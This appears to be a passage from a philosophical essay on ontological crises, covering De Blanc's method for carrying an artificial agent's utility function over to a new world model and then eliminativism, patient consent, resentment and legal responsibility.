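De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to redirect an artificial agent's goals. The agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each state that its model of the world allows, and it aims for states with high numbers. If it adopts a model with different states, the old numbers no longer apply. De Blanc's method treats each new state as a mixture of old ones:

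value of a new state = sum over the old states of (probability that the new state corresponds to the old one) × (value of the old state)

A program finds these probabilities by searching for translations in both directions that let each model replace the other. The agent should be able to translate its situation from the new model into the old one, use the old model to predict an action's effect, and translate the answer back without losing much accuracy. The two models should also give similar predictions about what the agent will observe.

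De Blanc tested the idea on an agent in a corridor. The agent believed the corridor had four squares, and its goal was to stand at the right-hand end. It could move left or right, and could tell only whether it was at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learned that there were five squares. In the best translation from ten runs, the new end squares corresponded to the old end squares, and the new second and fourth squares to the old second and third. The new middle square corresponded about half to each of the old middle squares. The right-hand end therefore kept its value of 1 and every other square had a value of 0, so the agent would still head for the right-hand end.

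If the agent's goal had been to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would have given the new second square a value of 1 and the middle square a value of about 0.5. A value about desires might likewise be divided among several kinds of brain state, each of which would matter to some degree.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states, requires too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's possible observations and actions stay the same. A further limitation for values about minds is that the method picks the best available match but has no standard for when even that match is too poor. An agent with the goal of driving out demons might drive out whatever in its new model behaved most like a demon. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) objects that it is usually fairly clear how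 people would want to resolve the crises given as examples, which is true of the corridor but not of Ruth's case.

### Rebuilding a value, or keeping it in reserve

Churchland suggested that people might use a mature neuroscience to rebuild their standards for good thinking. They would learn what else a brain could do, and could then choose which kinds of activity to encourage, such as the more reliable ones. In one future he imagined, scientists describe brain states as solid shapes in a space of four or five dimensions. A sincerely asserted sentence is like a shadow of such a shape, and leaves out most of it.

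If Ruth's statement captured only part of the mental state that led her to sign it, a doctor with the right instruments might examine the state itself. He might discover that she feared the ventilator but did not mind being kept alive. This could help him treat her better, but he might also stop asking patients what they wanted. Churchland thought that even a successful new theory need not change everyday practice, because people seldom give up old ways without a practical reason.

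His proposal works better for standards of thinking than for ethics. Scientists could measure how reliably a brain predicts events. But consent gives a patient authority over what others do to her body, and no description of her brain would explain why she should have it. People would have to bring their concern for that authority to the new science, which they could do only if something like valuing survived.

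A conditional duty can be real even if its condition is never met. A man who promises to bring up his sister's children if she dies has made a real promise even if she never has any. If Ruth's doctor were certain that nobody wants anything, his conditional duty would never require him to act. But he could hardly be certain. He would wrong her if he ignored her statement and she did have desires, whereas he would not breach this duty by following it if she had none. So even a doctor who thought eliminativism was probably true would have a reason to follow the statement, unless another value counted against it.

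A contributor to *Three responses to incorrect folk ontologies*, an online discussion, suggests keeping a mistaken idea where it works while recognising that it is fundamentally unreal. Doctors could keep talking about what patients want in this way, which would be convenient but would not explain why doctors should do what patients want.

### Practices that may not wait for neuroscience

Some philosophers deny that people need to prepare for such a discovery. In *Explaining Attitudes* (1995), Lynne Rudder Baker argued that whether someone has a belief depends on what she would do, say and think in various circumstances, not on whether her brain contains a matching state. If the same is true of desires, Ruth's doctor may already have all the evidence he needs. This view is close to Ryle's, and it too allows evidence about conduct to refute attributions.

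In his lecture "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson defended responsibility by starting with attitudes such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness. He doubted that a theory could make people give these up. If people did have a choice, he thought, they should consider what human life would gain or lose. He was answering worries about determinism. Eliminativism is a harder case for him because resentment depends on why someone acted. In his example, someone who steps on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt in a way that you do not resent the accident. If nobody ever acts out of contempt, such resentment is always mistaken, even if people cannot help feeling it.

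In *Morse, Mind, and Mental Causation*, Pardo and Patterson (2014) agree with Morse that courts may explain actions by reasons, but question whether those reasons have to be causes. One difficulty is that a desire can cause a person to do something without being their reason for doing it. In an example of Davidson's, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and this desire unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. The desire caused him to let go, but it was not his reason for letting go. Pardo and Patterson suggest that a reason may instead explain an action by showing its purpose. They argue that either this account or the causal one could support legal responsibility, without claiming that theirs is better.

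On the alternative account, a court could convict the assassin because he fired in order to kill, without knowing which brain states moved his finger. But the court would still have to distinguish him from a man whose finger slipped. If scientists showed that people's goals never affect what their hands do, it would be false that the assassin fired in order to kill. There is already plenty of everyday evidence against this, so courts need not wait for neuroscientists to rule it out. For example, people who learn that a gun is loaded usually stop pointing it at others.
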